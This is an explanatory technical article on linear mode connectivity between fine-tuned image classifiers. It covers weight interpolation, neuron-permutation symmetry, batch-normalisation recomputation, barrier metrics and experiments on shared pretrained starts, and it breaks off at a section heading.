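# Linear Mode Connectivity Between Fine-Tuned Models and the Effect of the Learning Rate

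## Fine-tuned models as points in weight space

A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called its weights, or parameters. Two networks with the same architecture have lists of the same length, so mixing the lists entry by entry, in any proportion, produces a third network. The two networks are linearly mode connected if every such mixture performs about as well as the originals. Networks that start from different random weights usually lack this property, and an even mixture of two good image classifiers can be no better than guessing. Copies of one pretrained network that are then trained separately on a new task are often linearly mode connected, which lets practitioners average several of them into one model. The average of two copies is sometimes more accurate than either one.

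### Weights, loss and error

A network's weights, listed in a fixed order, are the coordinates of a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 274,000 weights, and the version of VGG-16 used in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) has 14.7 million. The ordinary formulas for distance and straight lines still work in spaces with this many dimensions. Each point also has a loss, which measures how badly that network performs on a given dataset. The loss landscape is the surface formed by treating the loss as the height at each point.

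Anyone testing connectivity has to specify whether they are measuring loss or error, because the loss can rise along a path while the error stays flat. A classifier gives each class a score and converts the scores to probabilities. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class, averaged over examples. Error is the share of examples where the top-scoring class is wrong. A network that guesses evenly among ten classes has a loss of about 2.3 and an error of 90%. Two networks that put 51% and 99% on the correct class are both right, but their losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

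It also has to specify whether the loss is measured on training data, the examples the optimiser uses to adjust the weights, or on test data, which are held back to estimate performance on new cases. The two losses can differ greatly. *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) reports that ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has an average loss of 0.0022 on the training images and 0.35 on the test images. Training and test loss form two landscapes over the same weight space, and a point at the bottom of one may not be at the bottom of the other.

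### Training as movement

Training moves the point downhill. At each step the optimiser takes a small random batch of training examples, computes the gradient of their average loss (the direction in which that loss rises fastest), and moves the weights the opposite way:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ(t))

Here θ(t) is the weight vector after t steps, η is the learning rate, B is the number of examples in the batch, and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The sum runs over the batch. According to the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), too large a learning rate can make the process diverge, and too small a rate makes it slow. Variants such as momentum and Adam also use past gradients to compute each step, but η still scales the step.

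In most runs η changes on a schedule. For their standard ResNet-20, Frankle and colleagues started at 0.1 and divided the rate by ten after 32,000 and again after 48,000 of 63,000 steps. The effect of changing the rate is easy to see in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, where Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) raised and lowered it repeatedly. Test error rose while the rate was high and the weights took larger steps, then fell as the rate came down and the steps shrank.

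A batch gives only an estimate of the gradient over all the training data, and the estimate depends on which examples are in the batch. Many training programs also crop or flip the images at random. So two runs with the same starting weights and settings still follow different paths through weight space. This randomness is called SGD noise, after stochastic gradient descent, the procedure above. Experimenters can isolate it quite cleanly. *Flat oceans* (2026), for example, starts two copies of a partly trained network with the same weights and optimiser state, then trains them with only the order of the batches differing.

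Pretraining first trains a network on a large, general dataset. Fine-tuning then continues from the resulting weights on a smaller, task-specific dataset. The pretrained weights and the final weights of two fine-tuning runs are three points in weight space. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) pretrained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned them on chest X-rays, clip art, quick sketches and other images. On clip art, two fine-tuned networks ended 178 apart in Euclidean distance, while two networks trained on the same task from random weights ended 822 apart.

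### The line, its endpoints and the basin

Call the two trained models θ1 and θ2. The linear path between them consists of the models

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ1 + αθ2, for α from 0 to 1.

The trained models are the endpoints, at α = 0 and α = 1, and α = 0.5 is their plain average. Every value of α gives a complete network that can classify images, and checking the path means running a few dozen such networks on a dataset, with no further gradient steps. Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values of α. Two models have linear mode connectivity when the error barrier on this path, meaning the rise in error above a baseline set by the endpoints, is close to zero. ("Mode" is just a word for a well-trained, low-loss point.)

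People often explain such a result by saying that both models lie in the same basin. Much of the literature uses the word loosely, but Neyshabur and colleagues gave it a stricter definition. They define a basin as a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points, where the loss of a randomly chosen point is on average within a small amount ε of the region's mean loss. Just outside the region, the loss must on average be at least 2ε above that mean, whether one leaves by adding random noise to the weights or by continuing a straight line past the edge. Using test error as the loss, they found that two networks fine-tuned on ordinary photographs shared a basin with a mean error of 21.1% and an ε of 0.38 percentage points. Pairs trained from random weights shared no basin at any reasonable ε.

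This is a stronger claim than linear mode connectivity, because the region around one flat line could have almost any shape.

### Why the average of two good networks can be bad

Averaging two networks can fail even when both work, and a network with two hidden neurons is enough to show how. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise (ReLU). *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) gives a pair of such networks small enough to check by hand. In network A, the first neuron receives input 1 and the second receives twice input 2. The first output is three times the first neuron's value, and the second output equals the second neuron's value. Network B is network A with the neurons swapped and their outgoing connections swapped to match.

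In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of a weight matrix. The table's last row is the average of A and B, entry by entry.

| Network | First-layer weights | Second-layer weights | Output for input (1, 0) | Output for input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [1 0; 0 2] | [3 0; 0 1] | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| B (A with neurons swapped) | [0 2; 1 0] | [0 3; 1 0] | (3, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Average of A and B | [0.5 1; 0.5 1] | [1.5 1.5; 0.5 0.5] | (1.5, 0.5) | (3, 1) |

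A and B compute the same function for every input. The larger output gives the predicted class. Both networks put (1, 0) in class 1 and (0, 1) in class 2, but their average puts both inputs in class 1. The average's two hidden neurons are identical, each a blend of the two inputs, so its first output is always three times its second and its prediction doesn't depend on the input. As α varies, the error on these two examples is zero near both ends and 50% from about α = 0.15 to α = 0.85. A large barrier therefore doesn't show that the endpoints learned different things.

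Larger networks have far more room for this mismatch. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about 10^3498 function-preserving reorderings for a plain network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, and about 10^55109 for ResNet-50. Ordinary training doesn't favour any one ordering. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Structural Symmetries* that the usual random initialisations treat all neurons in a layer alike, and that if two neurons are swapped before training, gradient descent produces the same final network with those two swapped. The random starting weights therefore determine which neuron learns which feature, and two separate random starts give unrelated assignments. Permutation alignment corrects this mismatch by reordering one network's neurons to match the other's before averaging.

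Copies of a pretrained network start with each neuron in the same role. Suppose two copies start as network A, and fine-tuning moves the first weight from 1 to 1.2 in one and to 0.8 in the other. Averaging the two copies returns that weight to 1, and each neuron keeps its original role. Real fine-tuning changes millions of weights at once, sometimes by a lot, so this example only shows why a shared start should help.

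Very wide networks are an exception, because they can average well even when trained from separate starts. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged separately trained networks at 16 to 32 times their normal width without reordering their neurons, and accuracy fell by only about 0.5 to 2.7 percentage points. The averages' loss came close to that of the original networks only after the team rescaled the networks' output scores. The experiments used small image datasets and extreme widths, so the swapped-neuron problem should still be expected at ordinary widths.

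### Curved paths and straight ones

An older result sounds as if it contradicts all this. In 2018 two groups independently found that low-loss paths join separately trained networks after all. The paths were curved. Garipov and colleagues took two separately trained networks w1 and w2 and joined them with a simple curve,

φ(t) = (1 − t)²w1 + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w2,

in which θ is an extra set of weights that pulls the middle of the curve to one side. They then trained θ: pick a random t, compute the loss of the network at φ(t), take a gradient step on θ, repeat. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 the endpoints had a test error of about 7%. On the straight segment between them the error reached 90%, which is chance for ten classes. On the trained curve it never exceeded 7.01%, and the curve was only about one and a half times as long as the segment. Draxler and colleagues bent the straight line step by step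 with a method borrowed from molecular physics. On their paths between deep networks, test error rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on the harder CIFAR-100.

Draxler and colleagues also give a small example of a neuron swap, using a two-neuron network that solves XOR, the task of detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. Swapping the neurons gives another perfect solution, but every path between the two solutions passes through a network that gets at least one case wrong. With a spare third neuron, the solutions can be connected by a path on which every network is correct, though the path has several turns. The spare first takes over the second neuron's role, and the second neuron then changes to match the first while its output weight is zero. Similar steps complete the swap, after which the spare can be switched off.

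An optimiser finds a curve of this sort by tuning its free parameters to keep the loss low, and a different search finds a different curve. When Garipov and colleagues trained two bent paths between the same VGG-16 endpoints, the bends ended up 29.6 units apart, compared with 50 between the endpoints themselves. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, also found low-loss paths between separately trained image generators, and between separately trained models that match pictures with captions. Because these searches keep succeeding, a practitioner learns little about a particular pair of models from the existence of a curve. A straight line is a much stricter test because it has no free parameters and is fixed completely by its endpoints. It is also the relevant test for anyone who wants to average weights, because the average lies on the line.

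### What a practitioner has to find out

A common origin is a reason to expect low loss along the line between two fine-tuned models, but does not guarantee it. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) argues for optimism because such models share a very long training history and differ only by a short final stretch, but it grants that this does not make arbitrary pairs safe to merge. Someone with two fine-tuned models therefore first has to measure whether they are connected, which takes little compute.

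It is harder to establish whether the learning rate determined the outcome, because runs at different rates usually differ in other ways, such as how well they fit the training data when they stop. The rate scales every step, so a high one could plausibly carry two runs far enough apart to create a barrier between them, but the barrier alone doesn't show that the rate caused it.

Neither a flat line nor a barrier between two fine-tuned models shows how well they perform on new data, because both are defined by comparing the models on the path with the endpoints. Two models that make the same mistakes on new data can have a perfectly flat line between them. Neyshabur and colleagues found models between their fine-tuned endpoints that did slightly better on test images than either endpoint, but this does not mean that connected solutions are always good.

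## How to measure error along the line between two models

To test whether two fine-tuned models are linearly mode connected, work through these steps in order:

1. Check that the models have the same architecture and that their output layers list the same classes in the same order. Both output layers should also have started from the same weights.
2. Choose a grid of values of α from 0 to 1. At each value, build a network by mixing every weight of the two models, (1 − α)θ1 + αθ2.
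3. If the network uses batch normalisation, recompute its stored statistics for each mixture.
4. Measure the loss and the error of each mixture, on training data and on test data.
5. Repeat with several pairs of runs that differ in their random seeds.
6. Plot the whole curve, and state the baseline behind any single number taken from it.

Mismatched output layers and out-of-date normalisation statistics can each create a large error barrier between models that would otherwise average well, so it helps to rule out both before interpreting the results.

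### Output layers that match

The last layer of a classifier, or head, turns the features from the rest of the network, the encoder, into one score per class. A new task has new classes, so fine-tuning normally starts by replacing the pretrained head, and the simplest replacement has random weights. If each run draws its own random head, the two models share a starting point only in their encoders. *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026), which merges medical-imaging models, lists this among the ways that plain averaging fails. Its models start with the same pretrained encoder but learn their heads from scratch, and the encoder and head can drift at different rates.

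A little algebra shows where the harm comes from. Let W1 and W2 be the two heads, written as matrices, and let h1 and h2 be the features that the two encoders produce for one image. Suppose, as an idealisation, that the averaged encoder produces the average of h1 and h2. The averaged model's scores are then

½(W1 + W2) · ½(h1 + h2) = ½(W1h1 + W2h2) − ¼(W1 − W2)(h1 − h2).

The first term on the right is the average of the two models' scores, which is usually a good prediction. The second is an error term that is large only if both the heads and the features differ. Two heads trained on the same frozen encoder can be averaged safely because h1 = h2. Full fine-tuning also changes the features, and separate random initializations of the heads make W1 − W2 large from the first step.

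The remedy is to give every run the same head. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) uses two kinds, which gave similar trends. A linear probe freezes the pretrained encoder and trains only the head on the new task, and every fine-tuning run starts from a copy of that head. A zero-shot head needs no training, but it requires a model such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions and whose text encoder can supply the head's weights for each class. *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) also starts every run from a linear probe, because a random head may distort the pretrained features and because the probe keeps the fine-tuned weights closer together. Copying one random head into both runs would remove the initial mismatch but could still distort the features.

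"Every weight" in step 2 includes the biases and the learned scales and shifts of normalisation layers. Low-rank adapters store each weight change as a product of two small matrices. Averaging the matrices separately isn't the same as averaging the products, so the interpolation should use the products. The networks at α = 0 and α = 1 should always reproduce the errors already recorded for the two models. If they don't, the interpolation code is wrong.

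### Batch normalisation

Many image networks, including standard ResNets, contain batch-normalisation layers. For each channel, these layers subtract a mean, divide by a standard deviation, and apply a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch. At test time, the layers use running estimates stored during training. A mixture of two networks has no such estimates of its own because it was never trained.

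Mixing the two stored sets doesn't solve the problem. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, explain why with a short calculation. Let X1 and X2 be the values of one first-layer channel in the two endpoints, before normalisation, with equal variance and with correlation ρ across images. In the averaged network that channel has the value (X1 + X2)/2, and its variance is

Var((X1 + X2)/2) = ((1 + ρ)/2) · Var(X1).

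After permutation alignment, separately trained networks typically have a ρ of about 0.4, which makes the variance in the averaged network 30% smaller than in the endpoints. The average of the two stored variances hasn't shrunk, so the layer divides by too large a number and its output is too weak. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but the shrinkage seems to compound with depth. Jordan and colleagues found that in averaged VGG and ResNet-50 networks, the variance had fallen more than tenfold by the final layers, which then hardly respond to the input.

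The usual correction goes back to Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), who averaged weights from a single training run in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, then made one extra pass over the data to collect new statistics for the normalisation layers. In most software, this means running the training images through the network with those layers in training mode, without updating the weights. Jordan and colleagues found that about 5,000 examples were enough.

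Skipping this step can greatly inflate the measured barrier. For two permutation-aligned ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, the midpoint's accuracy was below 1% without correction and 53.2% with a correction equivalent to resetting the statistics. For two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, whose own accuracy was 95.5%, the full REPAIR method, which also corrects the outputs of whole blocks of layers, raised the midpoint's accuracy from 66.0% to 94.1%, reducing the measured barrier from about 29 points to about 1.5.

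Fine-tuned copies of one model should have more strongly correlated channels, and so less shrinkage, but their mixtures still need their batch-norm statistics recomputed. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) averages ResNet-18 weights from within one run, where reordered neurons are not an issue. Averages over long stretches of training still failed with a moving average of the statistics, but recovered fully once the statistics were recomputed. Recomputing improved generalisation in every case in that paper, so the endpoints need it too, or the mixtures get an unfair advantage. The recomputation should use training images, never test images.

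Layer normalisation, which most transformers use, computes its mean and standard deviation from each input, so it needs no such pass. In Jordan and colleagues' experiments with aligned ResNet-20s, the uncorrected midpoint was 88.4% accurate with layer normalisation and 34.7% accurate with batch normalisation. REPAIR raised both to 92.0%.

As Jordan and colleagues acknowledge, rescaling the inside of a mixture moves it off the straight line between the two models. The corrected curve is the right one for anyone who plans to use the averaged model, since they would make the same correction, but it is good practice to report the uncorrected curve beside it.

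### Three numbers from one curve

Write E(α) for the error of the network at α, so that E(0) and E(1) are the endpoint errors. Frankle and colleagues take the highest error anywhere on the path and subtract the endpoints' mean:

B_mean = max over α of E(α) − ½[E(0) + E(1)].

Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, use a different baseline, which they credit to Entezari and colleagues. On a plot of error against α, draw the chord, the straight line from one endpoint's error to the other's. The barrier is the greatest height of the curve above it:

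B_chord = max over α of { E(α) − [(1 − α)E(0) + αE(1)] }.

Ito et al. and Jordan et al. use the same formula with loss in place of error. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow et al., 2023) turns it into a yes-or-no definition, in which two models are connected if the loss never rises even slightly above the chord.

Neither barrier can be negative, so neither can register an improvement. For that there is the midpoint gain, which Wortsman and colleagues call the interpolation advantage:

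G = Acc(0.5) − ½[Acc(0) + Acc(1)],

where Acc(α) is accuracy, or one minus the error. The gain is positive if the averaged model beats the endpoints' mean accuracy. It uses a single point of the path, so it can miss a hump that lies to one side.

For example, two models have errors of 20% and 30%, the average of their weights has an error of 27%, and the rest of the curve stays on or near the chord. The highest error on the path is 30%, at the worse endpoint, and the endpoints' mean is 25%, so B_mean is 5 points. At α = 0.5, the curve is at 27% and the chord is at 25%, so B_chord is 2 points and the midpoint gain is −2 points. If the baseline is instead the worse endpoint, the rise is 0.

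The hump contributes none of the 5 points in B_mean. The path includes its endpoints, so its highest error is at least that of the worse model, and B_mean is therefore at least half the gap between the two models' errors. An error curve that rose in a straight line from 20% to 30% would also give 5.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal when the endpoints were trained at different learning rates, because such models often finish with different errors. Suppose we pair a model trained at a low rate with models trained at higher and higher rates, and the error of those models increases with the rate. B_mean then rises steadily even if every error curve is straight, which can look like evidence that high rates break connectivity. The chord is therefore the better baseline for comparisons like the one by Sadrtdinov and colleagues, who compared models fine-tuned at the lowest and highest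 rates in their range.

The two barriers are equal when the endpoints have equal errors, and otherwise they differ by at most half the difference between those errors. B_chord can also be larger than B_mean. If the curve between the same two models rose to 29% at α = 0.1, where the chord is at 21%, B_chord would be 8 points and B_mean would still be 5 points.

A weakness of the chord is that a bad endpoint raises the baseline for the whole path. For models that had started at very high learning rates, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found a barrier between the fine-tuned models in training error but mostly not in test error. They suggest that a high test error at one end may be the reason. In the worked example, B_chord is only 2 points, yet the average is 7 points worse than the better of the two models. A report of the barrier should always include the endpoint errors.

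Some papers define the barrier differently. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) defines it as one minus the lowest accuracy on the path, without reference to the endpoints. This makes little difference in that paper because every endpoint has an accuracy of about 99%, but for two models with 80% accuracy and a flat path, the same formula would give a barrier of 20 points. *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) divides B_mean by the endpoints' mean test accuracy so that tasks of different difficulty can be compared. A 2-point barrier then becomes about 2% for models with 98% accuracy and 5% for models with 40% accuracy.

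### When loss and error disagree

The loss can rise along a path without the error rising, if the interpolated models are only less confident in the right answers. The error can also rise without the loss rising, which is more dangerous because the loss curve doesn't show the problem. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained pairs of small fully connected networks from the same starting weights on separate halves of CIFAR-10. The test loss had no barrier, but the accuracy of the interpolated models was about 16% lower. They attribute this to overfitting. An overfitted network is confident even when it is wrong, which cross-entropy penalizes heavily, and mixing two such networks can reduce confidence in both right and wrong answers.

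Loss can fall along the line between two models even as error rises. In a made-up example, each endpoint classifies 60% of test images correctly, with probability 0.99 on the correct class, and misclassifies the other 40%, with probability 0.01 on the correct class. Its average loss is 1.85. The midpoint classifies only 45% of images correctly, with probability 0.5 on the correct class, and gives the correct class probability 0.1 on the rest. Its average loss is lower, at 1.58, but its error is 15 points higher.

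Training data can expose such a case. When Hepburn and colleagues used training images to evaluate the path between networks of the same kind from different random starts, the loss showed a clear barrier and accuracy fell steeply. On test images, the loss curve only flattened in the same place. But the two datasets can also disagree when nothing is wrong. Izmailov and colleagues found that the surfaces of training loss and test error have similar shapes but are shifted relative to each other, so a mixture can have a slightly higher training loss than an endpoint and a lower test error.

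Some of Hepburn and colleagues' loss curves dipped below the endpoints, rose in the middle and dipped again. A hump like that may not show up when its height is measured from the endpoints, so they measured it from the average of the two dips. Readers couldn't see this choice from a single number, which is one more reason to publish the curve.

Models along a path can behave differently even if loss and error are both flat. *Flat oceans* also measures how far the mixtures' outputs are from those of the endpoints, and finds appreciable changes along paths where loss and error stay low. Models on such a path can make the same number of mistakes but on different images.

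### Seeds, grid and threshold

The curve may differ from one pair of runs to another. Frankle and colleagues averaged the barrier over nine combinations, from three initialisations with three runs each. With fine-tuned models, the pretrained weights replace the initialisation, and the seeds set the batch order, the random cropping and flipping, and any dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training). Altıntaş and colleagues used separate seeds for data order and augmentation, which makes it possible to vary one while holding the other fixed.

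Five runs make ten pairs, but each run is in four of them, so the ten barriers are not independent measurements. Averaging the ten barriers is better than averaging the error curves and computing one barrier from the result, which gives a smaller number whenever the curves peak at different values of α. For example, two curves with narrow 10-point humps, one at α = 0.3 and the other at α = 0.7, average to a curve with two 5-point humps, so the barrier comes out as 5 points instead of 10.

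Frankle and colleagues evaluated 30 values of α, *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* uses 21, and Altıntaş and colleagues used 11, which they call the convention in the literature. Eleven points are enough for a broad hump. If the curve is a parabola of height H, the highest point on an 11-point grid is at most 1% of H below the true peak. An odd number of evenly spaced points is slightly better than an even number because it includes α = 0.5. A grid of 30 evenly spaced values that includes both ends goes from 0.483 to 0.517, so measuring the midpoint gain requires an extra evaluation.

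Frankle and colleagues set the threshold for counting a barrier as zero at 2 percentage points of error, both to allow for noise and to match the increases in error that earlier work had found along curved low-loss paths. Altıntaş and colleagues also give 0.02 as an example of a low barrier. The threshold is a reasonable convention, but it doesn't follow from the geometry, and its meaning depends on the task. The standard ResNet-20 in Frankle and colleagues' experiments had an error of about 8%, so 2 more points means about a quarter more mistakes. Their LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, had an error of 1.7%, which 2 more points would more than double.

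The threshold also works poorly with B_mean, because two endpoints whose errors differ by more than 4 points fail a 2-point test regardless of the path between them.

Thresholds on loss are even harder to compare. *Flat oceans* divides the height above the chord by the endpoints' mean loss and sets a limit of 10. For networks with a training loss of 0.002, that allows a rise of only 0.02. For networks with a loss of 0.3, it would allow a rise of 3, which would make the loss higher than that of guessing evenly among ten classes. Reporting the barrier itself, with its spread over pairs, is safest because readers can then apply their own limit.

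Sampling noise limits how small a barrier the test set can detect. An error of 25% measured on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Differences between points on one curve are usually less noisy, because every network is tested on the same images, but a barrier of a few tenths of a point from a single pair of models is still weak evidence of a real barrier.

### Small peaks near the ends

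A barrier describes the worst network on the path, while Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, studied the best one. They found that accuracy often rises slightly just inside each endpoint before falling towards the middle. They trained 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 at each of three widths, grouped them into 50 pairs per width, aligned each pair by permutation, and evaluated 25 evenly spaced mixtures per pair. To measure the gain without choosing the best point on the test set, they chose the mixing coefficient using the training data.

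Kiss and colleagues found that, for networks 16 times the normal width, mixing in 10% of the other model raised test accuracy by 0.181 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.137. The gain was 0.118 points at 8 times the width, 0.053 at 4 times, and negligible at normal width. These effects are small (0.18 points is 18 images in 10,000), but they depend on the direction of the move and on aligning the models first. Moving towards a random point at the same distance changed accuracy by −0.002 points, and moving towards the other model without alignment changed it by −0.073. Kiss and colleagues also chose the best α on the test set, which they acknowledge contaminates the result, and the apparent gain rose from 0.181 to 0.227. Anyone who picks the best α from a curve needs separate validation data. Wortsman and colleagues held back about 2% of ImageNet's training images for such choices.

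A coarse grid misses most of these peaks. The coefficient of 0.1 lies on an 11-point grid, but in the other settings Kiss and colleagues used coefficients between 0.003 and 0.08, which all fall between the grid's first two points. A plotting program joins those points with a straight line, so the peak doesn't appear. A 30-point grid does only a little better, since its first interior value is 0.034. Running a coarse grid first, then adding points near both ends and around the highest error, solves the problem with little extra computation.

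All of these networks started from separate random weights, so the study doesn't show that fine-tuned copies of one model have the same peaks. But the peaks it found are a good reason to check for them, and to be careful about calling a path flat after measuring error at only eleven points.

### Mistakes and the curves they produce

Many errors in the procedure leave a recognisable shape.

| Mistake | What the curve looks like | How to check |
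|---|---|---|
| Old batch-normalisation statistics | Correct at both ends, with a tall hump between them that can reach chance level | Recompute the statistics and see whether the hump shrinks |
| Heads from separate random draws | A hump that remains after the statistics are recomputed | Fine-tune both models again from one shared head |
| Classes in a different order in the two heads | One end near chance or below it | Compare the two lists of labels |
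| Code that mixes only some of the weights | One end doesn't match that model's recorded error | Compare α = 0 and α = 1 with the original models |
| Loading the same model twice | Perfectly flat, with identical ends | Compute the distance between the two weight vectors, which should not be zero |
| Leaving dropout on during evaluation | Jagged, usually too high even at the ends, and different on every run | Switch the network to evaluation mode and repeat |
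| Using B_mean for unequal endpoints | A straight slope, with a reported barrier of half the gap | Compute B_chord |
| Plotting only the test loss of overfitted models | Flat or sagging loss while accuracy falls | Add the error, and both curves on training data |
| Averaging curves over seeds before taking the maximum | A low, wide hump or several small ones | Plot each pair separately |

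## Experiments on starting from the same pretrained weights

Two image classifiers that start from the same pretrained network usually have no error barrier between them, whereas two that start from the same random weights usually end up with a large one, almost as if they had started from different random weights. A shared start therefore seems to help only if the shared network has already learned something, and much of the experimental work is aimed at finding out how much it must have learned.

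### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle and colleagues trained a network for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different batch orders and different random crops and flips. They then measured the error along the line between the two finished networks to find the k at which the barrier, or rise in error, disappears. The copies share only their random initial weights at k = 0 and are identical if k is the full length of training, so the barrier must disappear somewhere in between.

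With k = 0, the error on the path rose to the level of random guessing for four of the five networks. For the fifth, LeNet, it rose by less than one percentage point. The barrier shrank as k increased and dropped below the 2-point threshold early in training.

| Network | Dataset | Highest error on the path when k = 0 | Copies connected from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (digits) | Less than 1 point above the endpoints | The start | 0% |
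| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Random guessing | Step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Random guessing | Step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | Random guessing | Epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | Random guessing | Epoch 18 | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On training error, ResNet-50 took longer to become connected, and Inception-v3 never did at any k that Frankle and colleagues tried. The smaller networks became connected at the same step on both measures.

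Copies that split later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result without any change in the network itself. To check this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 but trained the copies for the full number of steps regardless of k. The barriers were indistinguishable from the earlier ones. The control also restarted the learning rate schedule at the split, so each copy of the standard ResNet-20 trained for another 32,000 steps at the initial rate of 0.1. Copies made after 3% of training still ended up connected. A high learning rate is evidently not enough by itself to separate two runs, at least when the network was already training at that rate.

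*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compares branches of two networks that had different initial weights. The branches split off at the same epoch and then saw the same batches in the same order, but they were not linearly mode connected. Their weight matrices also differed in which directions they amplified most, whereas those of connected branches tend to match. So branches have to share their early training to be connected, and training separately for the same length of time before the split is not enough.

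*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the splitting experiment with a much deeper network, ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, and again finds that the loss along the line between the two models falls as the split comes later. It also finds that barriers in curvature remain at splits late enough to remove the barriers in loss. Two models can therefore pass a connectivity test based on loss even when some of the models between them are noticeably sharper.

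### Fine-tuning from ImageNet weights

Fine-tuning resembles splitting a training run very late, except that the task changes at the split. The result may not carry over, because the new task has its own loss landscape and the pretrained weights may not be near a minimum of it.

Neyshabur and colleagues tested this with ResNet-50 on four tasks, using 50,000 training images for each. Three tasks came from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, clip art and quick sketches of the same 345 kinds of object. The fourth was CheXpert, which contains chest X-rays labelled for five conditions. For each task, they trained some networks from weights pretrained on ImageNet and others from random weights. Their version of ResNet-50 has no batch normalisation, so out-of-date normalisation statistics can't have caused any of the barriers they found.

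There was generally no barrier between two fine-tuned runs, but a clear one between two runs from random weights. This comparison is slightly unfair, because the fine-tuned pairs started from the same weights and the random pairs did not. An appendix corrects this by giving both random runs identical initial weights, which made the barriers only slightly smaller. Nearly all of the difference therefore comes from pretraining rather than from sharing a start.

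On the X-rays, there was a small barrier even within a single run that started from random weights, between its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and its final one. The fine-tuned runs had no such barrier.

The fine-tuned models were also closer together:

| Task | Distance between two fine-tuned models | Distance between two models from random weights | Distance from a fine-tuned model to the pretrained weights |
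|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art | 178 | 822 | 157 |
| Photographs | 193 | 815 | 165 |
| Sketches | 219 | 777 | 195 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 | 237 |

The last column helps show whether the models moved in similar directions. If two clip-art models had each moved 157 from the pretrained weights at right angles to each other, they would have ended up 222 apart. They were 178 apart, so their displacements must have had a substantial component in common.

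The X-ray row of the table makes it doubtful that models are connected because they stay close. The X-ray models trained from random weights were 255 apart, only about a quarter farther than the fine-tuned ones, but had a barrier between them. Distances on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the fine-tuned sketch models were 219 apart, which is not much closer, and had no barrier.

Feature similarity separates the fine-tuned pairs from the pairs trained from random weights much more sharply. Neyshabur and colleagues measured it with centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score that is 1 for matching features and close to 0 for unrelated ones. On the X-rays, two fine-tuned models scored 0.82 after the first group of layers and 0.16 after the last, while two models trained from random weights scored 0.009 and 0.04. On clip art, the fine-tuned pairs scored between 0.12 and 0.43, depending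 on the layer, and the random pairs always scored below 0.01. CKA doesn't depend on the order of the neurons, so differences in that order can't explain the low scores.

The paper's further claim that fine-tuned models make similar mistakes is weaker. On clip art, two fine-tuned models differed on 1,203 images, with one right and the other wrong, compared with 1,631 for two models trained from random weights. But the fine-tuned models also made far fewer mistakes overall. Of the images one model got wrong, the other got about 16% right in the fine-tuned pair and 13% in the random pair, so by that measure the fine-tuned models agreed slightly less.

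Neyshabur and colleagues then tested whether the fine-tuned models share a basin, which they define as a convex region where the loss is nearly constant and outside which it rises. To find the edges, they extended the line through each pair of models past both endpoints, from α = −1 to α = 2. Like the photograph models, pairs fine-tuned on clip art and on sketches met this definition, with mean test errors of 21.5% and 32.9% and typical variations of about half a percentage point or less. The fine-tuned models lay close to the edge, which is consistent with the finding that some models between them perform slightly better than either. But the search followed a single line for each pair, so the evidence covers only one-dimensional slices of these regions.

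All three DomainNet tasks in the same paper have the same classes, so a model trained on photographs can be tested on clip art, and two models from different domains can be averaged. More surprisingly, Neyshabur and colleagues found no barrier when they interpolated between models fine-tuned on different domains, and accuracy rose in the middle of the path. They concluded that the fine-tuned models from all the domains lie in one basin. A handful of linear paths can't establish that, but the results are encouraging for averaging models trained on related data.

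The pattern also holds for some newer architectures. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) covers transformers whose first layer contains a mixture of experts, a set of small sub-networks, only a few of which process each token. Models fine-tuned independently from the same initial weights had no significant barriers between them in nearly all configurations. The models had 2 to 12 layers, and the tasks included image classification and language modelling.

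### How small a disturbance can separate two runs

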